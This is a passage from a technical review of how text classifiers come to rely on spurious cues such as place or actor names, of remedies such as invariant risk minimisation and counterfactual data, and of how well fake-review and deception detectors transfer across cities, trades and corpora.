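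Hiding the premise shows that the labels leak into the hypotheses, but not that a model given both sentences uses the leak. Proebsting and Poliak acknowledge this, citing Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), who found that models able to succeed without the premise still take it into account. A low hypothesis-only score also doesn't prove that a corpus is sound. Hypothesis-only classifiers do poorly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), for which writers tried to compose hypotheses that would fool a trained model. But the paper also reports that in the later, harder rounds, a strong model given both sentences was not much better than one given only the hypothesis.

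Individual words still explain much of what these classifiers learn. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a simple classifier using single words and negations was more than 78% accurate at predicting which hypotheses a hypothesis-only model would label confidently. Words like "not" and "nobody" were the main signs of contradiction.

### Planting a cue of known strength

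When a text has no second sentence to hide, as with a hotel review, an experimenter can test whether a classifier relies on a particular cue by planting the cue, training the classifier, and then changing the cue's relation to the label. Grunenwald and colleagues did this with three tasks: judging whether readers found a book review helpful, sorting news articles into four subjects, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For each task, they created a false cue in three ways, one for each causal origin described earlier, which gave nine configurations.

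When the label generated the cue, they inserted a word before every common function word in the text, such as "the" or "of". Book reviews got "moon" or "sun", and plot descriptions got "pine" or "ash". They split the training texts into two halves, called environments. The inserted word matched the label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in the other. It never matched in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, so a classifier that predicted the label from it would be wrong every time.

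In the confounding experiments, the inserted word depended on a hidden variable that also influenced the label. The word matched that variable in 99% of texts in one environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test. In the selection experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues chose which texts to keep instead of planting words, so that helpful book reviews mostly had high star ratings and unhelpful ones mostly had low ratings. For news and films, the false cue was text length. The test sets contained only texts that broke the pattern.

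They compared ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM). In its ideal form, IRM looks for a way of representing texts for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Solving that directly would require a separate optimisation for each environment at every step, so researchers use an approximation that minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

where Φ is the score the classifier gives a text, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w is a volume control on the scores. If turning it up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the classifier pays a penalty.

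Suppose the planted word is the only cue in a balanced two-label task and matches the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. ERM fits the average, 80%, and gives the word a score of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. This score is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so the slopes are +0.14 and −0.14. The losses, measured as the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, add up to 1.00 across the two environments. They add up to 1.39 for a classifier that ignores the word, so ERM uses it. With λ = 100, the penalty on using the word is about 3.84, which raises the total to 4.84. Ignoring the word adds no penalty, because scores of zero have no slope, so that total stays at 1.39 and is now much the lower of the two.

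If the word matched 80% of the time in both environments, both slopes would be zero and IRM would keep it. IRM removes cues that vary between environments, whether false or genuine, and keeps those that don't. Grunenwald and colleagues confirmed this by narrowing the gap between environments while holding the cue's average strength fixed. IRM behaved like ERM when there was no gap, but even small gaps helped, and larger ones generally helped more.

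Both methods used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers. Grunenwald and colleagues kept DistilBERT fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top, so any difference between the methods comes from the objective.

| Task and origin of the cue | In-domain, ERM | In-domain, IRM | Reversed test, ERM | Reversed test, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews, label-generated | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
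| News, label-generated | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Films, label-generated | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Book reviews, confounding | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| News, confounding | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Films, confounding | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Book reviews, selection | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| News, selection | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
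| Films, selection | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points on the reversed tests and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points in-domain. The ERM results are the clearest evidence here that ordinary training can make a classifier depend on a false cue. ERM fell far below the 50% expected from guessing in three of the four two-label configurations with the largest gains from IRM: book reviews with label-generated words, films with label-generated words, and films selected by length.

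Whether IRM is worth using depends on how likely the cue is to reverse. Suppose that either the training conditions will continue or the cue will reverse completely. Based on the figures in the table, IRM is then the better choice if the chance of reversal is above about 4% for films with a planted word, or above 36% for news articles selected by length.

The size of the gains also depends on the penalty strength λ, which Grunenwald and colleagues set by comparing OOD accuracies. A user without labelled texts from the new corpus couldn't do this. In the confounding table from their search over penalty strengths, ERM has higher OOD accuracy than IRM for all three tasks at all four levels of label noise, by about one to three points, although they describe every IRM variant as consistently better than ERM. These figures are averages over different cue strengths, so the test conditions may have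 been milder than in the main experiment.

They also tested a naturally occurring cue, gender, which biographies reveal through names and pronouns and which is correlated with profession. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and resampled real biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual pattern in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other, then reversed the pattern in the test set. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels, because each profession's vocabulary otherwise predicted the label better than gender did. Averaged over ten pairs, OOD accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM.

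ERM relied less on gender when the professions' biographies were easier to tell apart. Its accuracy averaged 28.3% for the five pairs of professions with the most similar biographies, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4% for the five least similar pairs, such as rapper and nurse. In a single run with six professions, its accuracy was 70.6%, compared with about 17% for guessing. So a false cue does less damage when the genuine cues are strong. This is a problem for detecting fake reviews, where nobody has found a genuine cue that is both strong and reliable.

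### Actor names in film reviews

The experiment most like the problem of place names uses actors' names. Unlike "moon" scattered through a book review, a name such as Morgan Freeman has associations that a language model has already learned. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used short extracts from film reviews. They found actors' names with a name-recognition program and replaced some of them so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. At test time, they put each name into reviews of both kinds.

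They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to label the extracts. With planted names in about 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or 0.3%, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% with the original name to 54.3% with the actor from the negative reviews. On negative reviews, it fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the actor from the positive ones. When planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading name.

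Even when names appeared in only 0.1% of reviews, and only 80% of those reviews had the expected label, a misleading name lowered accuracy by about four points. This matters for rare place names, because a neural model can learn to rely on a word that is rare in the corpus, and average accuracy on ordinary test texts would hardly reveal it.

Grunenwald and colleagues used the same method to test IRM. They planted actors' names in 5% of the reviews, using Morgan Freeman to mark positive reviews and Adam Sandler to mark negative ones. The names matched the label every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then tested on three versions of each test review: one unaltered, one with the name that matched its label, and one with the name that didn't.

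| Test reviews | ERM | IRM with a strong penalty (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name misleads | 57.4% | 67.1% |

With ERM, changing one name moved accuracy by almost 30 points. The strong penalty reduced that to 5.5 points, but also lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on reviews with no planted name. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) raised average accuracy across all the test reviews from 73.9% to 74.5%, but a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 18.6 for ERM.

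The small difference that remains under the strong penalty overstates IRM's success, because it averages two effects that partly cancel. Inserting Freeman's name into negative reviews still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points. Inserting Sandler's name into positive reviews raised it by 5.1 points, so the penalty had turned his name from a negative cue into a positive one. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the two names may have unequal associations in DistilBERT's representation, so a single penalty suppresses them at different rates.

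Deleting "chicago" from a unigram classifier's input doesn't change the counts of any other words. DistilBERT represents a review as 768 numbers that mix the name with everything else in the text, so reducing the name's influence probably also removes some useful information.

### Where the network processes the name

Eshuijs and colleagues also looked for the parts of GPT-2 that produce the effect. Each layer of the model has attention heads, which move information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each word. The researchers ran the model on a review with the misleading actor and on the same review with a neutral name. They then copied one component's internal values from one run into the other and measured how much the balance between "positive" and "negative" shifted. A large shift means the component helps produce the effect.

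A few attention heads in the late layers had most of the direct influence. They attended more to the actor's name than to a neutral one and passed on evidence for a label. This information came mainly from the MLP layers, especially the first, which seems to look up features associated with the name. The first MLP layer and these heads connect the name to the label largely independently of the rest of the sentence, much as a weight in a unigram classifier does.

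Copying only this route from the run with the negative actor into the run with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the loss on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones, so other parts of the network must also contribute. When Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the heads, the average drop in accuracy from a misleading name fell from about 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. That is a better trade-off than the strong IRM penalty gave, though the model and training differ and the method requires knowing which heads to switch off. They studied only actor names in one type of network, so other shortcuts may take other routes.

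### Rewriting texts so that the label changes

In counterfactually augmented data, an editor changes as little of a text as possible to make a different label correct, and the training set includes both versions. Unlike planting, which ignores what the text means, these edits change its meaning. For example, "The service was great and we loved Chicago" might become "The service was awful and we hated Chicago". Chicago now appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts either.

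Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced this method in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). For natural language inference, editors revised either the premise or the hypothesis. When they revised the premise, the same hypothesis had two different labels, so its words alone could no longer determine the label. A neural classifier that saw only hypotheses had scored 69% on the Stanford corpus, and its accuracy fell to 44% after retraining on the original and revised pairs together.

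Training on revised pairs also raised accuracy on revised test pairs for models that saw both sentences. Training on 8,300 original and revised pairs gave 73.5% accuracy on original test pairs and 67.1% on revised ones. Training on the same number of original pairs alone gave 77.8% and 55.4%. Even 500,000 original pairs, which gave 90.4% on the original test, gave only 64.3% on the revised one, less than the 8,300 mixed pairs did. But the revised test pairs came from the same editing process as the revised training pairs, so some of the gain may come from learning the editors' habits.

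Later results on other corpora have been less consistent. *PairCFR* (2024) cites three studies in which training on counterfactually augmented data did not always improve out-of-distribution accuracy. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) traces the problem to edits that change only some of the features that determine the label. Crowd workers trying to make a quick, minimal edit tend to use the same simple patterns.

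Suppose, for example, that 100 positive hotel reviews contain "great" and "would stay again", and the editors make each one negative by changing only "great" to "awful". The edited reviews would be inconsistent, but hurried editing can produce such reviews. "Would stay again" now occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so its naive Bayes weight is ln(1), which is zero. The edits have neutralised a useful phrase along with "Chicago", because the method preserves only the cues that the editors changed.

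Looser edits may reduce this problem. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely while keeping them similar to the originals. Adding the rewritten reviews to the training data improved sentiment classification both in-domain and out-of-distribution, and in some settings worked better than adding edits written by people.

Machine-written edits can raise or lower accuracy, depending on their quality. *Macro* (2026) compares three ways of generating them in several languages. Only its own method consistently improved accuracy on both datasets, and one of the others lowered accuracy on both, by 0.8% and 2.2%. These tests used the original test sets, so they show whether the extra data helps on familiar texts, but not on new ones.

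### Removing a pattern to see whether the prediction moves

Edits can also test an existing classifier. The editor removes a suspected cue but keeps the label correct. If the classifier's prediction changes, it was probably relying on the cue. It is hard to know which cues to suspect, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search with language models.

A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that recur in them. For each pattern, it writes a description, such as "negation words in hypothesis", and a line of code that checks any text for the pattern. Another model reviews the code and sends back faulty versions for correction. A statistical test then keeps the patterns associated with a label in one part of the corpus and again in a separate part. For a multi-genre natural language inference corpus, this reduced 625 proposals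 to ten.

An association in the corpus doesn't show that a classifier uses the pattern, so Ravuru and Srivastava test the classifier in two further steps. First, they take examples where the pattern points to the wrong label and check whether the classifier predicts that label more often than it does without the pattern. Second, they have GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the correct label hasn't changed. The researchers count a pattern as verified if removing it significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label. They audited 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

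BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, on six. Removing the overlap from hypotheses that shared more than two words with the premise had the largest effect, lowering the probability of entailment by an average of 15 points. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points. Three patterns that affected BERT had no reliable effect on RoBERTa, even though both models learned from the same corpus, so which of a corpus's shortcuts a model uses also depends on the model.

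Only one pattern failed the test for both models: a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. It was also the pattern most strongly associated with its label, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee reliance. That is true in general, but the test may have had too few examples to detect reliance on this pattern. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, and its average effect of 7.4 points is as large as that of some verified patterns.

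For sentiment, by contrast, none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test passed verification. The search had found words such as "stupid" and "excellent", all strongly associated with the labels. They expected this result, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. The design of the test probably contributes too, because an edit that removes "stupid" but keeps the review negative has to express the complaint in some other way, so the classifier still has evidence for the same label. This fits Eisenstein's point that a word's association with a label doesn't make it a false cue.

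Ravuru and Srivastava also used the verified patterns to retrain the classifiers. One method gives less weight to examples that the patterns alone can classify. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set in which high word overlap is a misleading sign of entailment, and lowered accuracy on ordinary test pairs by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose about 4 points from 74.5%.

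A comparison on toxic online comments tests the value of abstraction more directly. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the training comments into groups using either the discovered patterns or single words, then retrained BERT's final layer on balanced samples from those groups. They measured accuracy on the combination of toxicity label and mentioned identity where the classifier did worst, such as non-toxic comments about Muslims. Accuracy was 71.8% with the patterns and 68.2% with single words that had passed the same statistical test. When they replaced the method that had worked best on HANS with its simpler version, the order reversed, with 66.0% for the patterns and 69.3% for single words. Broader patterns were therefore not always better, and this study used them to balance the training data rather than as inputs to the classifier.

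The code requirement also limits what the search can find. A program can check for "Chicago" or count shared words, but it can't easily check whether a review sounds like an advertisement. Removing a pattern may change other things in the text, and when several patterns occur together, the editor removes them all at once. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

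### From planted cues to natural ones

Planting words gives the strongest proof of reliance, because the experimenter knows exactly what changed. But the planted cues differ from "Chicago" in ways that affect the size of the result. Grunenwald and colleagues repeated their inserted words throughout each text. The actor names were rarer than "Chicago" but much more reliable, matching the label 85% to 100% of the time in the IRM experiment. In the invented hotel corpus, "Chicago" occurs in 45% of reviews, and only two thirds of those are fake. Natural cues also occur with related words, as when a writer who names the city also names the brand and mentions a husband. If one of these cues is removed, the classifier may use the others instead.

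The reversed test is also a worst case, since a place name is more likely to be missing from a new corpus than to have its association with the label reversed. In the actor experiment, the closest equivalent to a missing name is the set of unaltered reviews, which contain neither planted name. ERM was more accurate than strongly penalised IRM on those reviews, by 75.9% to 71.6%. IRM did better only when a name indicated the wrong label. Reporting only the reversed condition would therefore overstate how much most place names reduce accuracy, and how much removing their influence would improve it.

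IRM has had mixed results on natural corpora in several earlier tests that Grunenwald and colleagues review. Koh and colleagues (2021) found no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts that includes language tasks. Dranker and colleagues (2021) treated the genres of a natural language inference corpus as environments and saw little benefit, but IRM did better when they constructed environments that differed in a known bias. Peyrard and colleagues (2022) also got clearer results from removing a specific bias under controlled conditions than from training across broad, varied corpora. Natural divisions of a corpus don't necessarily separate texts where a false cue is strong from texts where it is weak.

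Natural corpora can also make a good cue look unstable. Suppose that on each of two sites, 60% of fake reviews and 30% of truthful ones name the city, but half of the reviews are fake on one site and only 10% on the other. A review that names the city then has a 67% chance of being fake on the first site and an 18% chance on the second. No single set of probabilities fits both sites, so IRM will tend to penalise the cue even though its rate within each label is the same on both. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the share of each label constant.

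For fake reviews, IRM would need labelled examples from several cities, with similar proportions of fakes or a correction for the difference. The original Chicago corpus covers only one city. Using its 20 hotels as environments wouldn't solve this, because "Chicago" is probably about equally predictive for each hotel, and the penalty would then leave the word in place.

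## Fake reviews tested across cities and trades

Planted words show how heavily a classifier can depend on a false cue, but how much accuracy it loses in practice depends on which cues real corpora contain and how the corpora differ. Li, Ott and colleagues (2014) ran an early test on fake reviews in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*. They trained a linear SVM on the Chicago hotel reviews, using single words as features, and applied it without retraining to hotel reviews from New York and to reviews of restaurants and doctors.

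The New York reviews came from an earlier collection. For each of the other two trades, the researchers bought 200 fake positive reviews from crowd workers, using rules from the original hotel experiment, and matched them with 200 genuine reviews.

| Test reviews | Accuracy | Share of fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| New York hotels | 79.9% | 75.8% |
| Chicago restaurants | 78.5% | 74.2% |
| Doctors | 55.0% | 72.5% |

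### A new city, then a new trade

The classifier still labeled four in five New York reviews correctly, although "Chicago" was no longer a useful cue there. Accuracy fell by somewhere between two and nine points, depending on the baseline. Within the Chicago hotels, Ott and colleagues had reached 88.4%, while Li and colleagues reached 81.8% with a different classifier and a larger set that included negative reviews. "Chicago" was probably one useful cue among many, and most of the others worked in both cities.

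The classifier appeared to transfer to restaurant reviews, but the city's name may still have served as a cue, because the fakes described ten popular restaurants in Chicago. It caught slightly more fakes in New York than among the Chicago restaurants, which suggests that losing the city's name did not badly damage it. This evidence is weak because the two sets differ in trade as well as city. The study had no reviews of New York restaurants, which would have separated the two effects.

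The classifier trained on hotel reviews did barely better than guessing on doctor reviews. Those reviews did contain cues, since a classifier trained on them reached 74.5%, but the hotel-trained classifier had not learned them. The gap was much smaller for restaurant reviews, where the hotel-trained classifier reached 78.5% and one trained on restaurant reviews reached 81.7%.

### The same features under two models

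This study's results are less clear-cut than the claim it is often cited for, that words fail in a new domain while LIWC categories and parts of speech carry over. The researchers compared all three kinds of feature under two models, the SVM and SAGE (Sparse Additive Generative Model), always training on hotel reviews. The last two columns below give the share of fake and of genuine doctor reviews that each classifier called fake. The final column is calculated from the precision they report (the share of flagged reviews that were fake) and the equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews.

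| Model and features | Restaurants | Doctors | Fake doctor reviews flagged | Genuine doctor reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, unigrams | 78.5% | 55.0% | 73% | 63% |
| SVM, LIWC | 74.5% | 52.1% | 97% | 92% |
| SVM, part-of-speech | 73.5% | 54.0% | 98% | 90% |
| SAGE, unigrams | 77.0% | 52.0% | 71% | 58% |
| SAGE, LIWC | 74.2% | 64.7% | 61% | 33% |
| SAGE, part-of-speech | 74.6% | 63.4% | 68% | 41% |

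On restaurants, unigrams came out ahead under both models. On doctors, the SVM did no better with abstracted features than with words. With 400 test reviews, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the three SVM figures are indistinguishable from one another. The abstracted features led only under SAGE, and there the lead is too large to put down to chance. (The flagging rates for SAGE with unigrams imply an accuracy of about 56%, not the 52.0% in the paper, but the order stays the same.)

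With LIWC or part-of-speech features, the SVM classified nearly every doctor review as fake. Li and colleagues suggest that doctor reviews in general contain more of the features that marked fakes among hotel reviews. If so, the features may still have distinguished fake doctor reviews from genuine ones, but with the classification threshold in the wrong place.

SAGE deals with this by giving the trade its own term. It models how often a feature f occurs as

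frequency of f ∝ exp(m + η(sentiment) + η(trade) + η(author) + interactions)

Here m is the feature's background level, on a logarithmic scale. Each η is a deviation from that level, and training pushes most deviations to zero. The author is a customer, a crowd worker or an employee. To classify a review, the model takes its trade and sentiment as given and picks the kind of author that makes the review's features most probable.

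An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose "I" makes up 4% of the words in genuine hotel reviews and 6% in fake ones. A classifier trained on hotels will put its boundary near 5%. Suppose patients use "I" twice as often as hotel guests do, so the rates for doctor reviews are 8% and 12%. Both are above 5%, so the hotel classifier would label almost every doctor review fake. SAGE can attribute the doubling to the trade and the remaining factor of 1.5 to the difference between genuine and fake reviewers, which moves the boundary for doctors to about 10%.

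The adjustment can't help unigrams in the same way, probably because many of the words that indicated fake hotel reviews, such as "hilton", rarely occur in reviews of doctors. Broad categories occur in both kinds of review. This fits the theory that abstraction makes features available in the new corpus, but that something else must correct for how common they are there.

That correction requires information about doctor reviews. The paper describes training on hotel reviews and doesn't explain how the model estimated the adjustment for doctors. Unlabelled doctor reviews would have been enough in principle, but the SVM didn't use any such information. The ten-point advantage therefore reflects abstracted features combined with knowledge of the target trade. The researchers didn't test the obvious simpler correction of centring each feature on its average within the trade before giving it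 to the SVM, so how much of the gap this would have closed is unknown.

### Cues that follow the writer

Many of the abstracted cues marked the same class in hotel and doctor reviews. Of the thirteen LIWC categories most typical of fake hotel reviews, eight were also among the thirteen most typical of fake doctor reviews, including "I", positive emotion and words about feeling. In both trades, numbers marked genuine reviews and singular proper nouns, such as "Chicago", marked fakes. But the past tense marked genuine hotel reviews and fake doctor reviews, and adverbs did the reverse.

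A more serious failure appeared when the reviews were still about hotels but different people wrote the fakes. Li and colleagues asked two employees from each of seven hotels to write ten positive fakes about their own hotel and ten negative ones about its biggest local competitor. Crowd workers' fakes lack spatial detail, as one would expect from people who have never been to the hotel. The employees' positive fakes had plenty of it, but their negative fakes about the competitor did not. Lack of spatial detail therefore seems to indicate that the writer doesn't know the hotel, so it is a sign of lying only when the liars are unfamiliar with the place.

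Grammatical cues were misleading in the same way. Crowd workers writing fake reviews used fewer nouns, adjectives and determiners than real customers and more verbs and adverbs, which fits older findings on how imaginative writing differs from informative writing. Employees praising their own hotel used even more nouns, adjectives and determiners than the customers did, and fewer verbs and adverbs. A classifier trained on the grammar of the crowd workers' fakes would therefore tend to rate the employees' reviews as more honest than those of real customers.

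Psychologists had reported that liars say "I" less, perhaps to distance themselves from the lie, but the people who wrote these fake reviews said it more. The researchers suspect that people inventing a visit overstate their own presence in order to be believed. Cultural differences do not seem to explain the result. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) cites work in which liars used fewer first-person pronouns in individualistic cultures and more in collectivist ones, but the crowd workers here were all in the United States, where the older pattern should have held. Faking a hotel review may be a different kind of lie from the ones psychologists had studied.

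Exaggerated sentiment was the most consistent cue. Fake reviews by both crowd workers and employees used more positive words than genuine reviews when praising and more negative words when criticising. This cue may transfer between kinds of reviews, but all these writers had been asked to praise or criticise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to lie amounts to approving the lie, which may change how they lie, and that practised fakers could learn to avoid the known signs.

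The kind of author may matter more than the city. A classifier could tell employees' hotel fakes from crowd workers' with 76.2% accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues' classifier also lost far more accuracy on Yelp reviews of the same Chicago hotels than the one tested in New York did, though Yelp's uncertain labels may explain part of the drop. Training on crowd workers' fakes and testing on employees' would have tested this more directly, but Li and colleagues used only crowd workers' fakes in their cross-trade tests. The employee sets are also small, with 280 hotel fakes from 14 people and 32 fakes about doctors from 15 doctors, so one person's habits could affect the averages.

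### Counting specific details

The grammatical form of a detail may depend less on the trade than the presence of spatial words does. Hotel and doctor reviews describe different things, but writers make both more precise with numbers, adjectives and prepositional phrases. Vogler and Pearl built seven features on this idea in *Using linguistically-defined specific details to detect deception across domains*. They counted exact numbers, proper nouns, runs of consecutive nouns such as "airport shuttle", and modifying phrases headed by prepositions or adjectives, and measured the length of the two kinds of phrase.

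The study used three corpora: 1,600 hotel reviews, 592 short essays about abortion, the death penalty or a best friend, and 720 answers to interview questions, in which people switched between telling the truth and lying every three questions. Whenever a feature differed significantly between truthful and deceptive texts in any corpus, the deceptive texts had less of it. The direction of the differences was therefore consistent, as one would hope for from a transferable cue.

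Within the hotel reviews, however, classifiers using single words and word pairs correctly identified 89% of truthful texts and 85% of deceptive ones, while those using the seven features identified 48% and 75%. The more important test was to train on two corpora and classify the third. Each corpus has equal numbers of truthful and deceptive texts, so accuracy is the average of the two recall figures.

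| Tested on | Words: truthful / deceptive recall | Words: accuracy | Details: truthful / deceptive recall | Details: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 70% / 37% | 53.5% | 22% / 81% | 51.5% |
| Hotel reviews | 72% / 31% | 51.5% | 61% / 49% | 55.0% |
| Essays | 84% / 19% | 51.5% | 27% / 82% | 54.5% |

Vogler and Pearl conclude that specific details help most when the change of content is large, and mainly in catching deceptive texts. On the essays, recall of deceptive texts rises from 19% to 82%, but recall of truthful texts falls almost as far, and accuracy gains 3.5 points at most. The highest F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.64 in any of these tests, below the 0.67 from calling every text deceptive.

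The published averages suggest that the classifier failed because the difference between corpora is larger than the difference between truth and lies. Deceptive hotel reviews contain more prepositional modifiers on average than truthful interview answers do (1.4 against 1.0 on the normalised scale). A classifier trained largely on hotel reviews will therefore label almost any interview answer a lie because it has too little detail. The same problem arose with the doctors. Even a feature whose direction is the same in every corpus fails if the boundary stays where the training corpus put it. The classifier needs a correction for the new corpus, which the seven features don't supply.

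Words worked better than specific details when the training and test reviews differed less. When the researchers trained on positive hotel reviews and tested on negative ones, words gave about 75% accuracy and specific details about 61%. Adding the seven features to the words barely changed the accuracy.

Exact numbers had by far the largest weight of the seven in all three tests across corpora. Li and colleagues also found numbers more typical of genuine reviews, for both hotels and doctors. But Vogler and Pearl cite a study of conference calls about financial reports in which deceptive statements had more specific detail than truthful ones, including numbers. Executives who misstate their accounts know plenty of real figures, much as the hotel employees knew real details of their hotels, such as the bathrooms.

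Proper nouns did not help distinguish truthful from deceptive texts within the hotel reviews, because both had the same average. The category may be too broad. Earlier studies suggest that fake reviews name the city, while genuine guests name particular streets and sights. If so, counting "Chicago" and "Michigan Avenue" together cancels out two opposite signals that counts of single words would preserve.

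### From hotel reviews to political statements

Vogler and Pearl describe two earlier studies that found a clear advantage for grammar. On the essays, training on two topics and testing on the third gave F-scores of 0.54 to 0.62 with single words, and features based on sentence structure raised them to 0.67 to 0.71. On isolated true and false sentences about any subject the writer chose, accuracy was 69.5% with part-of-speech features and 60.9% with words.

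The second result did not survive a change of classifier. Panda and Levitan (2023), in *Deception Detection Within and Across Domains*, used the same collection of sentences and found words ahead, with 60.5% against 55.4%. It was one of five corpora in their study. The others were the hotel reviews, fake and genuine news articles, essays by Americans on the three familiar topics, and short statements, mostly by politicians, that fact-checkers had rated. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier much like the SVM, on each corpus and tested it on all five, once with words and once with parts of speech. They did the same with BERT. Averaging their results gives:

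| | Words | Parts of speech | BERT, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on the training corpus | 66.8% | 60.3% | 72.5% |
| Tested on another corpus | 50.2% | 51.1% | 51.0% |

Part-of-speech features lost nine points of accuracy on average and words lost almost seventeen, but both ended at the level of guessing. Words lost more because they started higher, so the smaller drop is not evidence that grammar transfers better. The size of a drop is a poor measure of a feature unless the accuracy after the drop is still useful.

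The hotel classifier's score fell the most. Using words as features, it scored 88.7% on hotel reviews, 51.5% on news, 50.3% on the isolated sentences, 45.0% on the essays and 36.0% on the political statements. Only 35% of the political test statements counted as truthful, so a classifier that called almost all of them truthful would score about 36%, and the low score may not mean that a cue reversed. Panda and Levitan also counted "half-true" statements as deceptive, and detecting a politician's half-truth is probably not the same task as detecting an invented hotel stay. The essay score comes from 80 texts, so its standard error is more than five points.

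Adding labelled texts from the target corpus helped a great deal. A word-based classifier trained on the essays scored 48.8% on hotel reviews, and adding a third of the hotel training reviews raised that to 83.4%. The essays probably contributed nothing, since training on them together with all the hotel reviews gave 89.1%, and training on the hotel reviews alone gave 88.7%. Adding hotel reviews to the full news training set lowered accuracy on news from 63.3% to 57.1%. When BERT was trained on all five corpora at once, its accuracy on hotel reviews dropped from 90.9% to 72.2%. The researchers suspect that the corpora contain conflicting signals, with the same feature indicating a lie in one corpus and the truth in another. In terms of the error bound, this means that no single classifier does well on all of them.

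They also tested whether a user could pick a good training corpus in advance. They measured the distance between corpora in eight ways and correlated each measure with BERT's accuracy. Only one correlation was statistically significant, at −0.52, and one such result in eight could easily be due to chance. Choosing the nearest corpus by the best-performing measure gave an average accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 51.1% for choosing at random. Even choosing with hindsight gave only 56.5%, so there was little to gain from choosing well.

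### Whether any general cue exists

Vogler and Pearl write that psychological research makes a general linguistic cue to deception unlikely. Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Independent Deception*, call this conclusion hasty. They object mainly to a 2019 survey that found no general stylistic trace of deception. The survey reported no search strategy, and 15 of the 17 papers it covered included at least one author from the same group of nine. It also omitted a meta-analysis of 44 studies and 79 cues, which found that liars express more negative emotion and mention fewer sights and sounds. However, the effects were small and varied with the situation.

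Verma and colleagues' objection to the survey is fair, but their evidence for general cues is weaker than they suggest. They gathered five collections of real material (product reviews, job scams, phishing emails, political statements and fake news) and looked for features that helped classify the texts in each. Six function words ("and", "in", "is", "of", "on" and "the") and ten part-of-speech tags helped in all five. But a feature can help in every collection without being a transferable cue. If "the" marks scams in one collection and honest text in another, it will still appear on the shared list.

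They then trained BERT and RoBERTa on one collection at a time and tested them on the others. Of the 20 pairings, ten beat a coin flip and eight did clearly worse. Four of the ten successes were on job scams, where a coin flip is easy to beat because only 4% of the listings are fraudulent, which gives it an F-score of about 0.08. Models trained on fake news beat the coin flip on every other collection, which is the study's best evidence for a shared signal. The researchers suspect that the size of the news collection partly explains this.

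Velutharambath and colleagues argue instead that earlier success came largely from how researchers collected the texts, so they tried to collect truthful and deceptive texts in the same way. In their corpora, people argue for a claim such as "camels store water in their hump", and the argument counts as deceptive if the writer doesn't believe the claim. Truthful and deceptive writers thus do the same task on the same topics, and both kinds of text include true and false claims. Because arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, the later versions record writers' beliefs before as well as after they write.

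In all three versions, one in English and two in German, the standard cues had negligible correlations with deception, and every kind of classifier performed near chance. In older English corpora, some of the cues correlated weakly with the label, but they differed from corpus to corpus. This is strong evidence against cues that would work for any lie, but weaker evidence about reviews. Someone who argues insincerely about camels doesn't have to invent an experience, which seemed to be why the crowd workers' reviews lacked spatial detail. The writers also had little at stake.

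### Recent detectors

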